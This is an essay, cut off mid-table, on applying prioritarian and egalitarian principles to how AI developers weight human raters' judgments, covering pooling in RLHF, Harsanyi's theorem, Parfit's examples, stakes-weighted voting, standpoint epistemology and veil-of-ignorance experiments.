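# Prioritarian and egalitarian principles in eliciting normative judgments for AI

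## Normative judgments, pooling and the two principles

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge such things as whether a reply is harmful, a decision is fair, or a post breaks a rule. They then train the systems on these judgments, usually giving each one equal weight. Two traditions in moral philosophy suggest alternatives. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself, or that people have a claim to equal standing. Both traditions developed around questions of income, health and welfare. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying them to the judgments from which AI systems learn.

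In a hypothetical case, a company asks 100 raters (the people whose judgments it collects) whether a post about a religious minority is harmful. Of the 90 raters outside the minority, 18 say yes, as do eight of the ten who belong to it. With 26 votes for "harmful" and 74 against, the post enters the training data as harmless under majority rule, even though most raters from the minority judged it harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that where most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes, a system that learns from their pooled answers will almost certainly cause harm.

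### Judgments and preferences

The company in this example asks for a normative judgment, a verdict on whether something meets a standard. A preference is a report of what someone would like. A person's judgment can differ from their preference, as when someone enjoys a cruel joke but still judges it harmful.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that most of the data that developers call "human preferences" consists of judgments against a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness. This distinction affects how one should combine the answers. In their hypothetical example, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Counting the answers equally works well enough for estimating how much immediate enjoyment the feature would bring, but not for deciding whether the feature is acceptable, which the users were not asked. For that decision, one might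 instead give copyright holders a veto.

The framing of a question can change people's judgments, as Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They invented four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. For each rule, they took 2,000 images or text snippets and had 20 people label every item in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, people said only whether certain features were present, such as whether a dog was large, and the researchers worked out from the answers whether the item broke the rule. In the normative condition, people read the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. The factual condition produced more violations under all four rules, by less than 8 percentage points on average for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for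 meals and pets. Among the more contested meals, about 63 per cent received significantly different labels in the two conditions. A gap remained even when the factual group was told what the labels were for, and models trained on the factual labels found too many violations. Developers who want to know whether people think a rule has been broken evidently need to ask them that directly. The experiment did not ask people what they liked, so it gives no estimate of how far enjoyment and judgment diverge.

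### From comparisons to a reward model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant method of this kind. Raters rank alternative outputs by some criterion. The developer combines the rankings where several people have judged the same output. The developer then trains a reward model on the results to score any output. Finally, the developer adjusts the main system so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

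The third step needs an assumption about how a score relates to a choice. The common one is that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value to the chooser. For two outputs, A and B, this gives the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and the prediction depends only on the gap between them. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A leads by one point, it predicts that A wins 73 per cent of the time, and if A leads by two points, 88 per cent. In training, the developer already has the choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible.

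Suppose the same 100 raters now compare two replies, one that repeats the post's claim and one that declines to, and again split 74 to 26. The best fit puts the first reply ahead by ln(74/26), or about 1.05 points. The result would be the same if the 26 dissenters were randomly scattered among the raters. The formula assumes a single shared scale of value plus noise, so it counts a consistent disagreement between two groups as noise.

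### Why developers pool

Pooling means treating all raters' answers as one dataset and weighting each answer equally. It takes little effort and requires no information about who the raters are. There are also better reasons to pool, and which of them applies depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles.

Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to review. Disagreement among raters is then mostly error, and averaging removes it. Or raters may supply evidence about some fact, such as whether a post does harm. A result that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet then applies. If each of 101 people judges independently and is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if most raters share a blind spot and each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about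 2 per cent of the time, and recruiting more people of the same sort makes it even less accurate.

In Coyne's remaining role, raters have a kind of authority, as a small legislature that represents the public. Majority rule is the default way to settle disagreements in a legislature, and it has its own egalitarian appeal because each answer counts as one vote. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept losing a vote when they have other chances to be in the majority. A small minority that is outvoted on every post about itself has few such chances on the questions that concern it most.

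### Harsanyi's theorem

Writers on AI alignment who want a deeper justification for adding up what people want usually turn to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. In the statement by Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, it has three assumptions:

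- Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the consistency conditions under which a person acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.
- The preferences of the social observer, who ranks lotteries on behalf of everyone, satisfy the same axioms.
- The observer respects unanimity (the Pareto principle). If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer; if some prefer the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first.

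It follows that the observer's utility for any lottery p is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights a and a constant b:

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

The result is fairly robust. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that when the observer violates unanimity slightly, the group's utility function differs from a weighted sum by at most half the permitted violation.

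Harsanyi's theorem gives pooling only limited support. Its assumptions don't make the weights equal; Harsanyi needed a separate argument for that, about an observer who does not know which person he will turn out to be. In a long-standing objection, the economist Amartya Sen also argues that the utilities need not measure welfare. If someone prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a certain $500, her utility function rises more between $500 and $1,000 than between nothing and $500. This reflects her attitude to risk, but it need not mean that the second $500 would do her more good than the first. Summing welfare requires knowing how much good each amount would do her. Mongin and Pivato think the objection falls short of a refutation, since further axioms could make the utilities measure welfare, though the theorem alone does not.

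They put more weight on a different difficulty, which is that the theorem assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities. When people differ in both their beliefs and their values, no observer can respect unanimity, satisfy the corresponding axioms and give every person positive weight. Raters who disagree about a post will often disagree about its likely effects, so for harm judgments, agreement on probabilities looks like the weakest assumption.

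Pooling does not compute Harsanyi's sum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that RLHF on many people's comparisons amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how many rivals each voter ranks beneath it. The rule ignores how strongly voters prefer one option to another. Suppose that leaving the post up lowers the well-being of each of the ten minority members by 10 units, while removing it lowers the well-being of each of the other ninety by 1 unit. The sum favours removal, which loses 90 units in total rather than 100. If everyone votes by self-interest, however, leaving the post up wins by 90 votes to 10. Some objections to pooling are therefore objections to counting votes without weighing how much each voter stands to lose, and a plain utilitarian could share them.

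### The principles as formulas

A welfare function combines the well-being of N people, written w₁ to w_N, into one score for the whole outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) assumes that these numbers can be used to compare both levels of well-being and gains and losses between people. A rater's "yes, harmful" is not yet a number of that sort, and it is disputed whether such scores can be compared between people.

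The plain sum, or utilitarian rule, is w₁ + … + w_N. The prioritarian sum is

g(w₁) + … + g(w_N)

where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave, which means that it always rises but rises ever more slowly. An extra unit therefore adds more to the score when it goes to someone lower down. Many functions fit that description. A convenient family bears the name of the economist Anthony Atkinson:

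g(w) = w^(1−ε) / (1−ε), or ln w when ε = 1

The priority parameter ε sets how much extra weight the worse off get. Some papers write ρ for 1 − ε. At ε = 0 the formula is the plain sum of the levels, and at ε = 0.5 it ranks outcomes by the sum of the square roots of the levels. A small gain to a person at level w has weight w^(−ε), so a person at 10 gets twice the weight of a person at 20 when ε is 1, and four times the weight when ε is 2. The levels must be positive numbers.

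As ε grows, the ranking approaches maximin, which picks the option whose worst-off person fares best. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second worst off, then the third, and so on. The rank-weighted sum, or generalised Gini rule, ranks people from worst off to best off and multiplies their levels by fixed positive weights that decrease from the worst off to the best off. A person's weight therefore depends on her rank, whereas in the prioritarian sum it depends only on her own level.

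Pluralist egalitarianism values both total well-being and equality. In its simplest form, an outcome's score is total well-being minus I, a measure of inequality. Total well-being is included because someone who cared only about equality would be indifferent between everyone faring equally well and everyone faring equally badly.

Three axioms separate these rules.

Under the Pigou–Dalton axiom, moving a fixed amount of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off person makes the outcome better if it narrows the gap between them and affects nobody else. So (7, 5, 25, 5) is better than (10, 2, 25, 5).

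Separability: the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on the levels of people who fare the same in both.

Continuity: if one outcome is better than another, it stays better after small enough changes in people's levels.

| Rule | Pigou–Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prioritarian sum (Atkinson with ε above 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | No | No | Yes |
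| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank-weighted sum | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total minus inequality | Yes, on standard measures | Depends on the measure | Depends on the measure |

Maximin fails the first axiom because a transfer between two people who are both better off than the worst-off person does not change the minimum. Leximin fails Continuity, which in practice means it would keep the worst-off person's headache from getting slightly worse rather than cure any number of marginally better-off people of a serious illness.

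*Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* gives an example of the rank-weighted sum with weights of 3, 2 and 1, from worst off to best off. Able and Baker are at 50 and 100 in the first outcome and at 54 and 90 in the second. A third person, Rick, fares the same in both. If Rick is at 70, the second outcome scores higher, by 392 to 390. If he is at 10, the first scores higher, by 230 to 228. A developer using such a rule therefore has to know how well off people are even when the decision doesn't affect them.

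The plain and prioritarian sums also satisfy Anonymity, the principle that swapping who is at which level makes no difference, so neither can favour a minority as such. The prioritarian sum gives members of a minority extra weight only where they are worse off.

### Parfit's two children

The best-known test case comes from Thomas Nagel, who imagined a parent with one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. The healthy child would gain much more from the suburb than the other would from the city, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the other. Parfit (1995) put numbers on the choice in *Equality or Priority?*, the 1991 lecture that made prioritarianism a subject of wide debate. The healthy child is at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the other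 is at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. Each unit is an equal benefit, whoever gets it, so the numbers already account for a given amount of money doing more for the poor.

| Rule | City (20, 10) | Suburb (25, 9) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 30 | 34 | Suburb |
| Square roots (ε = 0.5) | 7.63 | 8.00 | Suburb |
| Logarithms (ε = 1) | 5.30 | 5.42 | Suburb |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | −0.1500 | −0.1511 | City |
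| Rank weights 2 and 1 | 40 | 43 | Suburb |
| Maximin | 10 | 9 | City |

Mild priority for the worse off is not enough to reach Nagel's verdict, because one unit for the second child has to outweigh five for the first. With an Atkinson function, this requires ε to be above about 1.9. With a rank-weighted sum, the worse-off child's weight must be more than five times the other's. Two prioritarians can therefore disagree about where the family should move. Parfit accepted that his view leaves the amount of priority to judgment. He also warned that such figures look more precise than the facts behind them. That matters here because a different choice of zero point could add 10 units to every level, which would move the threshold for ε from about 1.9 to about 3.2.

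For Parfit, the view is distinctive because it is concerned only with people's absolute levels. People at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. In the same way, benefits to the badly off matter more because of how badly off they are, and would matter just as much if nobody were better off.

Harsanyi's assumptions also give rise to an objection to prioritarianism. Suppose one policy gives either Carlie 80 and Dave 20 or the reverse, at even odds, while another gives both of them 50 for certain. Each has an expected level of 50 under either policy, so if only expected well-being counts for each of them, both are indifferent and unanimity requires society to be indifferent too. But a prioritarian thinks (50, 50) is better than either (80, 20) or (20, 80), and so prefers the second policy however the first turns out. No prioritarian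 rule can satisfy both unanimity about prospects and the principle that a policy with the better outcome in every possible event is the better policy. Utilitarian rules can satisfy both. Prioritarians may reply that any rule that meets Pigou–Dalton faces the same conflict, or they may deny that expected well-being is the right guide to what is good for a person under risk. The second reply removes the conflict if caution about a person's own prospects follows the same curve g.

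### Levelling down

Egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself face what Parfit called the levelling-down objection. If the better off suffer a misfortune that brings them down to everyone else's level and helps nobody, inequality disappears, so on this view the change must be better in one way. Parfit gave the example of blinding the sighted without giving their eyes to the blind. A prioritarian sees nothing good in such a change, since no one gains.

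Moderate egalitarians reply that when levelling down benefits nobody, the loss of well-being always outweighs the gain in equality, so they would never recommend it. Parfit (2012) answered that a theory can be wrong about which facts make an outcome better even when its overall verdicts are acceptable, and moderates still count the levelling as one point in the outcome's favour. Other egalitarians give up the claim that inequality makes outcomes worse and object only to unjust treatment. They can have reason to remove an inequality only when doing so helps the worse off, but their view gives them no objection to inequalities that no one brought about.

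In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin argues that egalitarians can resist the objection. He accepts that levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect, but rejects the idea that he thinks gives the objection its force, that nothing can be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. Suppose a woman can conceive a child now, whose life will be barely worth living, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will be happy. Conceiving now is worse for no one, since the first child would otherwise not exist, yet most people think it the worse outcome. If the premise fails there, it cannot settle the question about equality. Parfit thought the objection had great force but was not decisive.

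Prioritarians and egalitarians differ more in their arguments than in their formulas. *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* reports a theorem that any ranking that respects unanimity, Anonymity, Pigou–Dalton and Continuity can be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. This includes prioritarian rankings. In Parfit's case with ε = 2, the city is as good as both children being at 13.33, and the suburb is as good as both being at 13.24. If inequality is defined as the total minus twice that common level, it is 3.33 in the city and 7.53 in the suburb. The suburb offers 4 more units of well-being but adds 4.2 units of inequality, so the city ranks higher, as it did under the prioritarian sum. A developer can adopt this formula without deciding whether equality has value in itself. The choice of inequality measure still matters, because with a Gini-type measure, people like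 Rick, whom the decision does not affect, can again reverse the result.

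## Deciding who counts as worse off, and why their judgments should weigh more

The prioritarian and egalitarian formulas apply to people's levels of well-being, but a rater who calls a post harmful is judging the post, which may mostly affect other people. Giving priority to a badly off person's welfare doesn't commit anyone to giving her judgments extra weight. For example, a rater may be poor and ill but have no connection with the minority that a post attacks. His poverty and illness give others a strong reason to help him, but not to trust his opinion of the post over anyone else's. To justify giving a person's judgment extra weight, we need a further premise, either that her judgment provides information about a harm that other judgments lack, or that she has a right to more say over the decision.

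### The proposal

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for both premises. For judgments of harmfulness, they suggest selecting the raters whom the potential harm would affect most directly. When raters disagree sharply, they suggest that a developer might even give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. They describe such approaches as prioritarian or egalitarian, citing the political philosopher John Rawls for the second term, so "egalitarian" here means concern for the worst off. Neither suggestion uses a priority parameter or a measure of well-being, both of which a strict prioritarian would want.

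Their copyright example, in which copyright holders can veto a feature that most users would enjoy, rests on other grounds. One is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which requires rules that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, mutual respect requires taking a claim of ownership seriously even when most people would gain from ignoring it. The other is that everyone might prefer the veto if they understood and reflected on its benefits and drawbacks. Neither reason depends on copyright holders being badly off, so a millionaire novelist would have the same veto as a struggling one.

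Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against confusing any such rule with the standard of what is right. A rule for combining answers is only part of a decision procedure, and developers should choose the procedure that best serves their standard given what they can find out, even if the procedure doesn't resemble the standard. In the earlier example of voting by self-interest, a utilitarian, who gives nobody priority, wants the post removed, which happens if only the minority's votes count but not if all votes count equally. Conversely, a prioritarian might count votes equally because she doubts that developers can work out who is worse off. Developers therefore need evidence of a weighting rule's effects to defend it, and can't just name the moral theory it resembles.

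### Four ways to be worse off

A rater can be worse off in at least four senses. She may be socially disadvantaged in general, through poverty, ill health or discrimination. She may be the most exposed to the harm in question, or the least satisfied with what the system does. Or the data may represent her least accurately, so the reward model often mispredicts her answers.

Suppose a post urges a boycott of shops whose owners belong to a religious minority, and lists the addresses. The company's system removes it. Four raters, with invented figures, might stand as follows:

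| Rater | Well-being (0–100) | Loss if the post stays up | Satisfaction with removal (0–10) | Answers the model predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 0 | 6 | 85% |
| Ben | 70 | 15 | 9 | 80% |
| Carla | 80 | 0 | 1 | 88% |
| Dev | 65 | 1 | 7 | 55% |

Ana, who is unemployed and seriously ill, is the most disadvantaged, but the post has nothing to do with her. Ben is a prosperous shopkeeper whose address is on the list. Carla believes that platforms should never remove political speech, and she is furious about the removal. Dev speaks a dialect that few other raters speak, and the model predicts his answers little better than chance.

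A rule that defers to the worst-off rater would pick a different one of these people under each meaning of "worse off". The two suggestions from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can also favor different people. Ben is the most directly affected, but Carla may have the strongest objection, and a rating of intensity alone can't distinguish her convictions from a threat to his livelihood. Dev's problem is one of measurement, so the company should collect more answers from people like him. Once the model predicts him as well as it predicts everyone else, he has no claim to extra weight on that ground.

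A prioritarian would consider both how badly off someone is, as in Ana's case, and how exposed they are to the post, as in Ben's. Ana's disadvantage would matter a great deal if the post affected her. Because it doesn't, she gets no priority in the decision about it.

### Three ways to count

The choice of weights can decide the result. In the earlier example of 100 raters, 80 per cent of the ten raters in the minority group and 20 per cent of the other 90 judged the post harmful. Weighting each person equally gives a share of 26 per cent for "harmful", weighting the two groups equally gives 50 per cent, and counting only the minority group gives 80 per cent. Under majority rule, the first weighting classes the post as harmless, the second produces a tie, and the third classes it as harmful.

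Weighting by stakes can produce any share from 26 up to nearly 80 per cent, as long as members of Y have at least as much at stake as members of X. If each member of Y counts k times as much as each member of X, the share is

(18 + 8k) / (90 + 10k)

A majority for "harmful" requires k to be above 9. A developer who sets k at 3, thinking that members of Y have three times as much at stake, gets only 35 per cent for "harmful". Giving each group equal weight has the same effect as setting k at exactly 9, a number that reflects the sizes of the groups rather than the harm. The result also depends on how the developer draws the group boundaries. Splitting X into two groups of 45 with the same views lowers the average from 50 to 40 per cent, while splitting Y into two instead raises it to 60 per cent.

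### Stakes as a reason for more say

A moral argument for giving some people's judgments more weight can start from Rawls's difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls meant it for the "basic structure" of society, the major institutions that distribute rights and opportunities. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI systems are now part of that structure where they influence bail, welfare benefits, credit or access to jobs. These systems profoundly affect people's life chances, and they affect whether inequalities build up until some people can no longer deal with others as equals. Gabriel thinks a system used in these settings should make the worst off as well off as any alternative design would, not just better off than they are under the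 status quo. He finds the case less conclusive for search engines and recommendation systems.

Rawls's difference principle gives only limited support to weighting judgments. It applies to what a system does to people, so a developer could satisfy it with any method of counting answers that led to the right system. Rawls also has a separate principle that gives everyone the same basic liberties, including political ones, so if rating resembles voting, his theory seems to favour equal votes. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also argues that applying the difference principle to individual algorithms does not make a society fair.

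*Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) argues more directly that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". Brighouse and Fleurbaey think equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they plausibly are in a general election. A stake is an effect on how well a person's life goes, and strong feelings alone do not create one, so Carla would get little extra say. When stakes are very unequal, they argue, equal power is disrespectful because it subjects people with a lot to lose to the will of people who are barely affected. They also propose that trustees exercise the share of power belonging to anyone who cannot represent herself. For posts that endanger small children, this would mean finding raters to answer on the children's behalf.

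Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, imagine three people voting on three proposals, each of which matters immensely to a different person and very little to the other two. Each person votes for the proposal that matters most to her and against the others. If their votes count equally, all three proposals fail by two to one, and everyone loses what she cares about most. All three pass if votes are weighted in proportion to stakes.

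Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a theorem that links such votes to the prioritarian sum. Let I(x) be how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a concave function like the g of the prioritarian formula. For a choice between x and y, each person's vote has the weight

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

If everyone votes according to their own interests, the weighted majority always picks the option with the higher prioritarian sum. The votes for x add up to the total gain from choosing x over y, measured in units of f, and the votes for y add up to the total loss. So x wins exactly when the gains exceed the losses.

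For example, suppose each of the ten minority members is at 20 if the post comes down and 12 if it stays up, while each of the other ninety is at 39 if it comes down and 40 if it stays up. Without priority for the worse off, each minority member's judgment has a weight of 8 and each other member's has a weight of 1, so the post stays up by 90 to 80. With logarithms (ε = 1), the weights are 0.511 and 0.025, so the post comes down by 5.1 to 2.3.

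Someone may have a lot at stake in the choice between A and B but nothing in the choice between B and C, so the weights have to be worked out separately for each pair of options. A developer would need a weight for each rater on each post. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still needed once the stakes are known, because stakes show how much a choice matters to a person but not which option they favor. A company may know that a post full of slurs matters more to the people it names without knowing whether they want it deleted or kept up as evidence.

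The assumption about self-interest is harder to meet, because raters are supposed to judge whether a post is harmful, not which option is better for them. In the example, 18 members of X call the post harmful and two members of Y do not. The logarithmic weights give "harmful" 61 per cent of the weighted vote, compared with 48 per cent under weights of 8 and 1, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the winning option has the higher prioritarian sum. Brighouse and Fleurbaey expect votes cast for the general good to reinforce the better option on the whole, which is plausible only if the voters are good judges of the general good.

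Angell and Huseby accept weighting by stakes but object to adding priority for the worse off. They imagine one person whose life plans depend on a decision and another whom it barely affects, but who is slightly worse off than justice requires. They say Brighouse and Fleurbaey must give the second person the larger stake. The theorem's weights do not lead to that result. If the first person would fall from 50 to 30 and the second from 45 to 44, logarithms give the first about 23 times the weight. The objection does succeed against a cruder scheme that gives disadvantaged raters like Ana extra weight on every post.

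Another of their objections, which applies more widely, is that badly off people may hold mistaken views about justice and use their extra votes to support policies that make them still worse off. A rule that ties weight to disadvantage would then give them even more votes next time. Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves find it hard to say what a democrat should do when women support decisions that confirm their subordination.

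### Knowing more about the harm

The epistemic justification does not need a theory of justice. If people exposed to a harm know more about it, their answers are better evidence, and a developer has reason to rely on them more. John Stuart Mill used a version of this argument to propose extra votes for the educated. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that knowing more gives nobody the right to represent other people's interests, and that experts should instead persuade the voters. They make an exception for cases where everyone has the same interests and differs only in information. This exception fits raters who supply evidence, in Coyne's sense, better than it fits raters who act as a small legislature.

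How much extra weight the affected people should get depends on how much more they know. When judges share an aim, make independent errors and have no prior reason to favour either answer, the most reliable rule gives each judge a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that the judge is right. Suppose members of Y are right 80 per cent of the time and members of X 55 per cent. Each member of Y then gets about seven times the weight of each member of X, but the post still counts as harmless because "harmful" wins only if the ratio is above nine. Members of X get zero weight only if they do no better than chance.

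These figures make X look more reliable than it is, because its ninety members may share the same blind spot and so provide much less evidence than ninety independent judges would. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) note in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that real voters almost never meet the usual assumptions of independence and competence. They also point out that an argument from accuracy assumes there is a correct answer, which people who are skeptical of moral facts may not accept.

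Standpoint epistemology studies how social position affects knowledge, including whether the people affected do know more. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, gives the example of an able-bodied designer making a city block accessible. Someone who lives with a disability will probably have noticed obstacles that the designer has not. This advantage comes from the person's social location. Toole distinguishes it from a standpoint, which people achieve by examining their experiences together and working out what causes them. Outsiders can also achieve a standpoint, and some insiders never do. A form that asks raters for their religion or disability therefore records their social location, but not whether they have a standpoint.

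Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Lidal Dror's *Is There an Epistemic Advantage to Being Oppressed?* for the claim that people who suffer a harm tend to know more about its effects. Dror thinks oppressed people tend to have more relevant experience and a stronger motive to understand their situation, but that others could in principle learn most of the same things, and are to blame when they don't bother. Toole reports that he also thinks oppressed people can be influenced by the ideology that justifies their treatment. This makes group membership a rough proxy for knowledge, which supports asking affected people and taking their reasons seriously, but a well-informed outsider could be just as good a rater. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* similarly argues on epistemic grounds for seeking out evidence from the oppressed, and leaves open whether moral reasons could justify something closer to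 full deference.

Dror makes an exception where what an experience feels like affects whether a claim is true. Vanello (2025), in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, argues that Dror and Toole still overlook part of what makes a wrong bad, which is the pain of having to make sense of oneself as someone who has suffered it. Vanello holds that people who have been through this understand the wrong in a way others do not, so a historian's knowledge of the Holocaust cannot replace a survivor's testimony. Vanello does not conclude that victims are better judges overall.

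Harm judgments often fall under Dror's exception. Whether a joke humiliates its targets depends partly on what it is like to be one of them, so the targets have evidence that others can get only secondhand. By contrast, an audit can show whether a lender's model rejects more applicants from one district, and living there adds little evidence. The epistemic case for giving extra weight to the judgments of those affected is therefore stronger for insults and threats than for many of the institutional decisions Gabriel has in mind.

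### The case for equal votes

The best argument for equal weight is that people have equal standing. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* starts from the idea that each individual's opinion should have equal weight. Many political theorists regard this as the defining feature of democracy, and the paper quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl on the equal intrinsic worth of all human beings. A company that assigns one person a weight of 1 and another a weight of 9 is publicly ranking them, whatever its reasons. Brighouse and Fleurbaey refuse to grade ordinary adults by moral competence because a low public grade would injure people's interest in recognition. If people have a right to an equal say, the procedure matters for its own sake as well as for its results.

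Someone also has to set unequal weights. Angell and Huseby object that a rule favouring the worse off builds in one theory of justice before anyone has voted on it, although people disagree about justice and have a claim to settle it together. In AI development, the company would usually decide which groups exist, who belongs to them, what each has at stake and how large ε should be. By choosing k, the company can choose the result, and it may have commercial reasons to prefer one. Equal weights leave it less room to influence the result.

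Members of X have to live with the system too. When an assistant refuses a request because of its training, the people who chose that training have limited what the user can do with it. Counting only Y would let ten people set those limits for a hundred. Steingrüber and Baum observe that this amounts to coercion only if users can't easily go elsewhere, so the complaint is most serious when one system has become the standard tool for some purpose. They also point out that giving everyone's vote the same weight is itself a moral assumption that some people might reasonably reject, and that a vote can't justify its own rules. So equal weighting needs a defence as much as any other scheme does, even though it is the default.

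The political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, whom Angell and Huseby discuss, propose giving everyone the same total voting power and letting them spread it over decisions as they like. This keeps equality but allows for different stakes, and no one has to measure those stakes. Suppose the 100 raters judge ten posts and have ten votes each. Members of X put one vote on every post, while members of Y put all ten on the post about their religion. Each member of Y has ten times the weight of a member of X on that post, just above the threshold of nine, and 52 per cent of the votes are for "harmful".

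Angell and Huseby reject the scheme because it equalises a resource without regard to how it affects people's control over their own lives. If all ten posts in the example attacked Y's religion, its members would have to spread their votes as thinly as everyone else, and the share for "harmful" on each post would drop back to 26 per cent. The scheme therefore helps a minority that is attacked occasionally but not one that is attacked constantly.

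## Asking people to choose a principle without knowing their own position

A company that sets the weights on people's judgments can choose the result, and raters who know which group they belong to have a reason to favour weights that help it. One remedy is to have people choose a rule before they learn whom it will help. Rawls called this the veil of ignorance. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel proposed using it to select principles for AI.

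The veil can change a decision even among people who give no priority to the worse off. In the earlier example of voting by self-interest, everyone knows which group they belong to, and the post about the minority stays up by 90 votes to 10. If nobody knows their group, each person has a one-in-ten chance of being in the minority and losing 10 units of well-being if the post stays up, which is an expected loss of 1. Each person also has a nine-in-ten chance of being in the majority and losing 1 unit if the post comes down, which is an expected loss of 0.9. Anyone who minimises their expected loss would therefore vote to remove the post.

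### Running the procedure

The designer first describes the positions. Suppose four people harvest trees in separate fields, which yield 2, 6, 12 and 20 trees without help. An AI assistant can raise the harvest by four trees in each of the two poorest fields or by eight in each of the two richest. The designer explains the two rules, shows the harvests they would produce, and checks that participants can match each rule to its harvests.

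| Rule for the assistant | Poorest field | Second | Third | Richest field | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the poorest fields | 6 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Collect the most trees | 2 | 6 | 20 | 28 | 14 |

Each participant chooses a rule before learning which field is hers. She then sees the outcome and explains her choice in her own words. Next, the designer gives her a different field and asks whether she would choose the same rule again, knowing how it would now affect her. A comparison group follows the same steps but learns its members' fields before the first choice, so the designer can measure the effect of not knowing.

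The second question tests Rawls's claim that people would still endorse a rule they chose behind the veil of ignorance after learning their own position. If people drop a rule as soon as it disadvantages them, a developer can hardly cite their earlier choice as consent to it.

### Rival predictions

Harsanyi expected people behind the veil to treat every position as equally likely and maximise their expected utility. If every tree is worth the same to them, they will choose the rule with the higher average, 14 trees against 12. Rawls expected them to follow maximin and choose the rule that guarantees at least 6 trees instead of 2, however much the richest fields could gain under the other rule. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) reports doubt about both predictions because it is unclear how anyone could know what all rational people would accept. It also notes that Rawls applied maximin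 only to primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which people need whatever their plans. A game about trees is therefore a loose test of his theory.

A vote for helping the poorest fields would not refute Harsanyi either, because a participant may value her tenth tree less than her second. If the value of a harvest rises with the logarithm of its size, helping the poorest fields also gives the higher expected utility, whereas the other rule does slightly better if value rises with the square root. A single choice between these two rules therefore can't show whether a participant follows Rawls or is a cautious follower of Harsanyi.

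The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a position between them. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that a rational person may give extra weight to the worse possibilities, over and above how much she values each outcome. In one version of her theory, a benefit that someone has a probability p of receiving counts for p² of its size. Under the first rule in the table, a participant is certain of 6 trees, and has a three-in-four chance of at least 4 more, an even chance of at least 2 beyond that, and a one-in-four chance of a further 8. The rule's value to her is

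6 + (9/16 × 4) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/16 × 8) = 9.25

The same calculation gives 8.25 for the second rule, so she helps the poorest fields. She would switch if the assistant could add more than 12 trees to each of the richest fields, whereas a follower of maximin never would. Buchak thinks a policy must be justifiable to every reasonable person, including the most cautious, so the choice behind the veil should be as cautious as it can reasonably be. For society, this leads to a rank-weighted sum, with weights here of 7, 5, 3 and 1 from worst off to best off.

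Nebel (2020) replies in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that this reasoning goes wrong when a policy's effects are uncertain. The table adapts one of his examples. Cat and Dan face two equally likely events, and the numbers are their levels of well-being.

| Policy | Event 1 (Cat, Dan) | Event 2 (Cat, Dan) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 52, 24 | 24, 52 |
| Q | 32, 32 | 56, 24 |
| R | 24, 32 | 56, 32 |

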